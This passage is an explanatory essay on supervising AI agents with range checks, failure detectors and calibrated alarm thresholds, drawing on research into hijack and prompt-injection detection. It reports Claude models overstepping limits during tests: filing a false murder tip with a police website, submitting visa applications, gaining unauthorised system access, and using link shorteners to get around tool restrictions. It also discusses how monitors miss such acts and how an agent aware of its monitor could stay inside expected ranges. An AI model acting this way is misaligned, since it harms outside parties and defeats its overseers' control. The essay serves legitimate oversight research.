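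A version with two rules caught 95.5% of failures, and its alarms were right 1.02 times as often as those of a monitor that flagged everything. This ratio was highest on the airline data, at 1.27. On the retail data, the closest to the refund agent, it was 0.95, so the shop would have done slightly better by picking runs at random. The AUC figures show that the sequences contain information about failure, but a simple threshold on loops uses little of it. The sequences also contain less information early in a run. For SWE-agent, one classifier's AUC rose from 0.66 after a quarter of the run to 0.77 at the end.

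### Detectors trained on failed runs

PrefixGuard, a detector by Huang and colleagues, uses more of the content of each step. It records the tool, its inputs, the result and any error, then assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 types. It learns these types during training instead of taking them from the tools' names. A small neural network updates the estimated risk of failure after each step. Training requires only a label for whether each past run succeeded, so nobody has to mark where the failed runs went wrong.

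Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's alarm threshold on successful runs, aiming to flag no more than 10% of them. On four benchmarks, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, averaged over several settings, with 15% to 39% of the run remaining. Two older methods caught at least 81% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came when the run was nearly over. The researchers did not measure performance on unfamiliar tasks or agents.

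Another approach is to create the faults artificially. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took fault-free traces, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. The errors included wrong tool inputs, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished. With the original traces, this gave 63,484 examples, half of them faulty. A small language model was then trained to detect the faulty traces and name the first wrong step. It detected 82.5% of faults, and 82.9% of its alarms were right. It identified the exact error in 53.75% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without this training. A shop that knows the wrong step can undo the work from that point instead of starting again.

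The 82.9% depends on half the traces being faulty, and would be much lower if faults were rare. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than an agent's own mistakes.

Speed matters if the shop holds each step until the monitor has checked it. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small detector that takes 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for a language model used as a judge. Over 50 steps, the detector would add 1.6 seconds and the judge about half a minute. Replaying a whole trace through Cho and colleagues' machine takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

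Most published results for such detectors come from conditions like those in training. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven detectors and found that none had been fully tested on a second benchmark.

### False alarms over a whole run

A monitor that checks every step of an agent's run has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it flags 1% of sound steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run is about 10% for 10 steps, 39% for 50 steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 87% for 200 steps. Steps in the same run are usually related, which tends to lower these figures, but the 1% rate alone is not enough to calculate by how much.

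Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid the problem by calibrating on whole sequences. Another model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, λ. A false alarm means that any step of a sound sequence falls below λ. Given n past sound sequences and a permitted false alarm rate ε, the method chooses the highest λ for which

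(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where R is the share of the past sound sequences that λ would have flagged.

Suppose the shop has traces of 199 sound runs and accepts false alarms on 5% of sound runs. Under the rule, λ can then flag at most nine of the 199, because (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. The shop takes the lowest score in each run, sorts these 199 values and sets λ to the tenth lowest. This is the same counting argument as for the lender's 999 loans, with a whole run in place of a loan. The steps don't have to be independent, because each run counts only once.

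Like the lender's 1%, the 5% is an average over possible sets of past runs. A stricter version keeps the rate below 5% for all but a chosen share of those sets, but it needs more past runs and misses more faults. If the shop has enough faulty runs to calibrate on, it can use the method to limit missed faults instead.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers, but not on agents that use tools. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. On average, the monitor flagged wrong mathematics solutions about halfway through. More complex methods sometimes caught more errors, but caught them later.

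The results depended heavily on the safety score. The monitor caught nearly all of one set of harmful answers using scores from a model trained for that kind of data, but less than 80% of another set using a general safety model. For one language model's mathematics, with a permitted false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions using a specialised checking model and about half using the language model's own confidence in its words.

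A single threshold also flags long runs more often than short ones. If half of the shop's sound runs have 10 steps and half have 100, and the steps are independent, a threshold that flags 5% of sound runs overall will flag about 1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. Customers with complicated problems would therefore wait more often. The shop could calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of task, as with the lender's groups of applicants.

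### When to rebuild the baseline

The calibration depends on new runs resembling the old ones. They may not if the shop changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, or if the mix of tasks changes. A new tool for exchanges has no history, so every run that uses it will look odd. If the shop tells the agent to ask for a photograph before each refund, sound runs will become longer. If the shop starts selling furniture, refunds will become larger. The rule that refunds can't exceed the payment stays valid after all of these changes.

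*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for software that supervises agents doing hospital coordination, such as finding a place in a nursing facility for a patient who is ready to leave. Each hospital unit first runs the agent in shadow mode, in which the agent drafts actions that are not carried out. The records from this period become the unit's baseline. A CUSUM test then checks for lasting departures from that baseline, and staff establish a new one whenever the procedure, the policies or the agent's model changes. A hospital that adopts the system also has to replay its own past cases to set local baselines before the agent can act.

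One quantity ClinGuard monitors is how often the checks approve the agent's proposals. It raises an alarm if this rate moves far from the baseline, and also if the rate reaches 100% when the policies haven't recently changed. A 100% approval rate could mean that the agent has become very good, or that it has found a way to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

ClinGuard is a proof of concept, and nobody has used it in live care. Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of fault into proposed actions, and the checks caught 91% of them in artificial patient records and 87% in real past records. They used only one language model, so they did not test what happens when a hospital switches models. The plan for rebuilding baselines is sensible but has no results yet.

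*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which the organisation suspends the agent when a provider releases a new model version, discards the old baseline and reinstates the agent only after building and validating a new baseline. This prevents staff from relying on an outdated range, but leaves the shop without its agent in the meantime. If the provider still offers the old version, the shop could keep using it while the new version runs in shadow mode.

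Cho and colleagues give a formula for how many traces a new machine needs. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing all r arrows, each of which appears in at least a share p of runs, it takes

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

traces, if the runs are independent. For SWE-agent's 51 arrows, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 693. A shop with 200 runs a day would need three or four days. This is enough to learn which steps follow which, but rare faults may not appear at all in so short a period.

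The shop may not know that the model has changed, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name, between which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every check one day and failed one the next. The difference may have come from a hidden change to the model or from ordinary variation.

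A regular test on saved requests can reveal such changes. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of requests whose type of result changes between versions, for example from a refund to a referral to staff. If the type changes for 60 of 1,000 saved requests, the share is 6%. Some of these changes may be improvements, so staff have to read them. The measure also misses a change from a $40 refund to a $90 one, because both are refunds.

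Some of the 6% may also be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews a study in which two OpenAI models gave different answers to the same question 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, with no change of version. The shop should therefore first run the old version twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 5% of them, a 6% difference after an update is no reason to rebuild anything.

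### One machine for four models

One result suggests that changing the model matters less than changing the tools. The three tau2-bench datasets contain runs of the same tasks by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all the models' traces, and it could follow essentially every step each model took. They conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the sequence of steps more than the language model does.

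This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the machine was built from all four models' traces and, by design, can follow nearly everything in them. A better test is to build the machine from one model's traces and replay another's. In that test, it could follow on average 96% of steps in the airline data, 97% in retail and 99% in telecom, so the models seem to move between tools in much the same ways.

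But checking whether an agent followed the steps could not predict failure. When the researchers trained a failure predictor on one model and used it on another, its average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.79. In retail it fell from 0.75 to 0.68, and for the worst pair of models it was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The models took the same kinds of steps but differed in how often they took each kind and in how they failed. All four models date from early 2025, and newer ones may plan their work differently.

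*Test Before You Deploy* found changes that these machines could not detect. Some versions of Claude returned data in a different format, added explanations when the request was for code only, or wrote in the wrong programming language. Two agents could make the same tool calls in the same order and still send different content.

A shop that changes only the model could probably keep its monetary limits and use its list of usual steps as a starting point. It would still need to recalibrate every threshold based on frequencies or risk scores, using sound runs of the new model. If it changes the tools, the list of steps is also out of date.

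## Do range checks scale to open-ended behaviour?

The shop's refund agent has one job and four tools. Many agents have a much wider remit. A company might give an agent a web browser, its files and its e-mail, and ask it to find out why sales fell last month. There are thousands of sensible ways to do this. The case for supervising such an agent with range checks rests on three premises:

- Harmful conduct changes some quantity that the monitor measures.
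- Normal conduct is stable enough to have a baseline.
- Alarms are few enough for somebody to investigate them.

If all three hold, the monitor can find harmful conduct without inferring the agent's goals. They hold fairly well for a lender's interest rates, but each is harder to defend for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

### Harm that looks ordinary

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and everyday work. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information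 about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

The measures that suit the refund agent would probably have shown nothing odd. The agent submitted one form with a few fields and spent no money. The order of its steps (open a page, read it, fill in a form, submit it) was normal for its task. An alarm for unfamiliar websites would have been useless, because nearly every randomly selected page is on an unfamiliar site. Even a rule against contacting government addresses could have missed this case if it matched only names ending in .gov.

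A block on all form submissions to live websites would have stopped the tip, whatever it contained. A list of sensitive sites would also have worked if someone had thought to include this one. Otherwise, the monitor would have had to process the form's contents and detect that the agent was offering evidence it did not have to the police.

Counting could have helped more in another case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests produced one visa application on the US State Department's website in May and 19 in August. Suppose the tests submit 5,000 forms a month, mostly to different sites. Another 19 would raise the total by only 0.4%, which would fall within any sensible range. But a monitor that counts forms separately for each website would flag 19 if the usual number is zero or one. Even then, it would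 raise the alarm only after the first application or two.

Anthropic sorts the conduct into four categories, which differ in how much they would affect simple measurements:

| Conduct | Likely effect on counts, sizes and times | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a sensitive form | None | A block on submissions, or a monitor that reads the form |
| Running commands on a server through a basic software flaw | A few extra requests | A monitor that reads the requests |
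| Reaching data behind a token or a fee | One extra download | A comparison with the access the agent is supposed to have |
| Using link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool | Requests to a kind of site that agents seldom need | A count of such requests, or a list of permitted sites |

Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence may show up in the numbers, because the agent has usually had a request refused first. But requests are also refused during honest work, for example when a page is down and the agent looks for the same facts elsewhere. A high count of refused requests is therefore weak evidence of misconduct, but it is a reason to read the trace.

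Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects, but the size of the measurements had nothing to do with that. If the tip had been believable, detectives might have spent days on it, and the monitor would still have recorded one form.

### Why normal is hard to define

Network security researchers met a similar problem years earlier. Intrusion detection systems watch the traffic on a computer network for signs of attack. By 2010, researchers had published many systems that learned what normal traffic looked like and flagged anything else, but few organisations used them. Most relied on descriptions of known attacks instead. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done so poorly in this field when it had done so well in others.

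Their main answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from thousands of both spam and ordinary messages, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover all normal activity, which is the "closed world" assumption the title refers to.

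Sommer and Paxson pointed out that real network traffic can vary enormously from one hour to the next, even on one network, in the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs. Totals over longer periods are steadier, but a small attack hardly changes them. When the detector does find something odd, an operator still has to work out what it means. For example, a burst of file sharing might break the rules at a bank but be acceptable at a university.

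Mistakes also do more harm when detecting attacks than in many other uses of machine learning. A bookshop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a security analyst can spend hours on a false alarm, and a missed attack can be disastrous. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers working on anomaly detection to choose a narrow target and explain why a particular kind of attack should change the quantity they measure.

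An open-ended agent's normal activity, like a network's, can vary widely. The agent might open three files on Monday, then 400 on Tuesday because somebody asked it to summarise an archive. A range wide enough to allow Tuesday's work would also let the agent copy 200 confidential files on Monday without raising an alarm.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026) measures how much detectors depend on familiar conditions. The study concerns agents that an attacker hijacks by planting instructions in something they read, such as an e-mail. Its main dataset, AgentDrift, has 12,536 artificial traces from five fields (e-mail, banking, web use, coding and medicine), each with its own tools.

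New tasks did little harm. When the researchers tested detectors on 35 tasks that had not appeared in training, but with familiar tools, they found no clear change in performance. New tools were a different matter. The researchers hid the names of some or all tools during testing, so that the detectors had to treat them as unknown. At the alarm thresholds set in training, the results were:

| Detector | AUC, all tools known | AUC, no tools known | False alarm rate, all tools known | False alarm rate, no tools known |
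|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 28% |
| The same, plus how often the agent used each tool | 0.88 | 0.79 | 19% | 66% |
| The ten measures, plus the sequence of tools | 0.94 | 0.67 | 5% | 74% |
| The sequence detector, trained with some tool names hidden | 0.94 | 0.79 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

The ordinary sequence detector was the best of the first three when it knew all the tools and the worst when it knew none. It represents each tool by a set of numbers learned in training, and all unknown tools share one set. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the detector never learned useful values for that set. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely solved this. Without that step, the more detailed detectors lost their advantage once somewhere between a quarter and a half of the calls used unknown tools.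 A company that keeps connecting its agent to new software could reach that point.

Alarm thresholds also failed for a detector that reads the text of each step, which lets it partly interpret the names of new tools. When the researchers left a whole field out of its training, its false alarm rate on that field rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% for three of the fields. For the other two, the share of hijacks it caught fell from about 80% to 34.5% and 62%. A range set on one kind of work can therefore be too narrow or too wide for others.

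The largest failure came on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial language models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Five types of detector trained on AgentDrift scored AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on it, no better than guessing. The same types trained on other AgentDojo tasks reached between 0.74 and almost 1, so the hijacks were detectable.

The detectors had apparently learned how each dataset was made. A detector that used only word frequencies was nearly perfect within either benchmark but scored 0.52 across them. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary traces used for training and in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five stock phrases from the attacks appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run.

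These tests are severe, because few companies would move an agent to work in which every tool was new, and an artificial dataset may exaggerate the effect. When the researchers left out one kind of work at a time from AgentDojo's recorded runs, the simplest detector did not consistently outperform the one that also counted tools. Still, the failure between benchmarks gives a company strong reason to distrust any baseline built from someone else's agents.

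### How many alarms at a realistic rate

In the test sets of the eleven evaluations that *What Standard Evaluations Hide* reviews, attacks or anomalies make up between 16% and 86% of the cases. In ordinary use they should be much rarer, and as with the lender's rare faults, most alarms are then false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and attackers hijack 20 of them, or 2%. With the study's results on AgentDrift, where the detectors knew all the tools, the company could expect roughly this:

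| Detector | Hijacks caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measures of behaviour | 16 | 278 | 5% |
| The same, plus how often the agent used each tool | 15 | 188 | 8% |
| The ten measures, plus the sequence of tools | 14 | 44 | 24% |
| Word frequencies | 15 | 0 to 4 | At least 77% |

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, the detector that counts tools creates 34 hours of work a day and the sequence detector creates about ten, which a small team could manage. The word-frequency detector relied on the dataset's stock wording, so its far better results are unlikely to hold in real sessions.

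Even a 2% hijack rate is high for a company that isn't under constant attack. If 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, or one a day, only 0.4% of the tool-counting detector's alarms would be correct, so analysts would read about 250 files for each hijack they found. For the sequence detector, about 1.5% of alarms would be correct.

The number of false alarms also depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble hijacks. AgentDrift includes some harmless lookalikes, and the tool-counting detector flagged 39% of them, compared with 12% of ordinary sessions. At a 2% attack rate, about 12% of its alarms would be correct if none of the harmless sessions were lookalikes, and about 4% if all of them were. Open-ended agents probably produce more lookalikes than narrow ones, since people ask them for unusual things.

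Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the scale of such checks at a large developer. It concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

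People could not have done that review, which would have taken about 770,000 hours at five minutes per transcript, or some 380 years of full-time work for one person. The premise that alarms are few enough to investigate can therefore hold at this scale only if another AI reads most of them first, and the result is then only as reliable as that AI. The result also depends on which transcripts are searched. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts left out the set that contained the fourth incident.

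Millions of false alarms are tolerable in a search of old transcripts because no task stops while the reviewer works. A check that intervenes during a task must raise fewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In a test, a false alarm ends one run, which the company can repeat. If a customer's agent has worked on a report for six hours, the same response could lose most of a day's work.

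### Counting actions and reading them

If harmful actions can look normal by number, size and order, the next step is to read their content. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared checks that read content with checks that don't, using sessions that run on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which attackers changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both.

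One detector used the name of each tool, the length of each result and a code number calculated from the inputs. Its AUC on new tasks was 0.64. The same kind of detector scored 0.89 when it used the text of the inputs and results, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 with that text. It makes sense that the text helps with attacks that alter a call without adding one. For example, if an attacker replaces the name of the file an agent is about to open, the agent still makes one call to the same tool.

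Zavrak also showed that a test can easily overstate how well a detector works. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, the detector without access to the text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64. It had learned which tools went with which task, and that doesn't help it find attacks on new tasks.

The advantage of reading content may be smaller than these figures suggest. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could have improved its score by recognising that model's style. Zavrak's detectors also need the complete session, so they can help with an audit but can't stop an action.

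Simple measures of behaviour were more informative in the October study, with an AUC of 0.83 on AgentDrift. The type of attack probably explains part of the difference, since a hijacked agent often takes extra steps, such as sending data or money to the attacker. But much of the signal came from the length of the tools' results, and in AgentDojo the difference in length was slightly in the opposite direction.

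Access to the text is not enough by itself, since the word-frequency detector failed on a new benchmark. AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions for a language model released by Meta, was the only monitor that did well on both benchmarks. For each step, the model reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the step serves some purpose other than the user's. AlignmentCheck had no training on either benchmark, and its AUC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with both language models the researchers tried.

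AlignmentCheck would still raise mostly false alarms at a 2% attack rate:

| Language model | Benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | Sound sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

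With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about one in three alarms on AgentDojo would be correct, a rate an analyst could handle. That figure may be optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the instructions on the same benchmark. On AgentDrift, the same monitor flagged almost a third of the sound sessions, so a company would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic before relying on the monitor.

A monitor that reads content also has to check for the right things. AlignmentCheck might well have passed the false police tip, because Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks for web pages and perform them, and the tip was one such task. To catch it, a monitor would need to check something else, such as whether the statement was true and who might act on it. The lender's range is similarly limited, because it tests only the interest rate, but a list of checks for everything an agent might do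 is much harder to complete.

None of the attackers in these results adapted to the detector. A system that can anticipate its monitor may do harm while staying inside the expected range.

### Where simple limits still work

A supporter of range checks can answer that a company doesn't need to recognise every harmful act as long as it can limit the damage. Hard limits on money, access and volume do this without any judgement about intent. The shop's refund limits and a broker's order limits cap the loss whether the cause is a bug, a thief or a misunderstanding.

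This answer is convincing for tasks where the harm grows with something the software can count, such as refunds, trades, bulk e-mails or deleted records. If an agent can send at most 20 e-mails a day, it can't send spam to 50,000 customers. But the limit wouldn't stop the agent from revealing a planned takeover in a single e-mail.

A limit on access can prevent some harms that a limit on volume can't. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped giving its internal evaluations live web access. An agent without that access cannot submit a form to the police. This restriction suits tests, and also work such as summarising documents, where the agent only needs to read. Travel-booking software has to submit forms on live websites, so its owner would need to approve particular sites or have a person confirm each booking.

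Access limits also have to be enforced. In the security tests that led to the four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Nothing enforced the restriction, just as nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million account limit. A company can find such mistakes by trying a harmless action that the limits should block from inside the agent's environment before each set of runs.

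Another answer is that many agents are narrow, so the older methods still suit them. An agent that matches invoices, resets passwords or books appointments repeats similar steps hundreds of times a day. Its owner can collect a baseline within days and learn the usual sequences with a finite-state machine. The October study partly supports this, since new tasks did little damage as long as the tools were familiar. Using these methods on narrow agents also follows Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the target narrow. A bank could treat an agent that only proposes loan rates much like its older pricing AI, even though SR 26-2 leaves agents out of its scope.

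How narrow an agent is depends more on what its tools can do than on its job description. If the shop gives its refund agent a web browser, "submit a form" can mean a refund request or a tip to the police, and a finite-state machine would record both as the same step. An agent with a command line has the same problem because it can run almost any program. A company that wants to keep its baselines useful should therefore give each agent specific tools, such as one that can only issue refunds, wherever the work allows.

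A company can check aggregate outcomes even when it can't judge individual runs. Suppose a coding agent makes 2,000 changes a month and programmers normally reverse 3% of them, or 60. The monthly count would usually vary by chance between about 45 and 75. If a new version of the agent raises the rate to 5%, programmers will reverse about 100 changes, and the monitor will raise an alarm without analysing any code.

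This works for frequent tasks whose results the company already records, such as software changes, reopened customer complaints, or sales forecasts. It can reveal that an agent has become worse on average, but one change that deletes a customer database raises the count only from 60 to 61. It can't help with a task the agent does once, such as negotiating the sale of a business. It also fails when outsiders are harmed and don't report it. The Philadelphia police could not have complained about the false tip in July, because they did not know about it until October.
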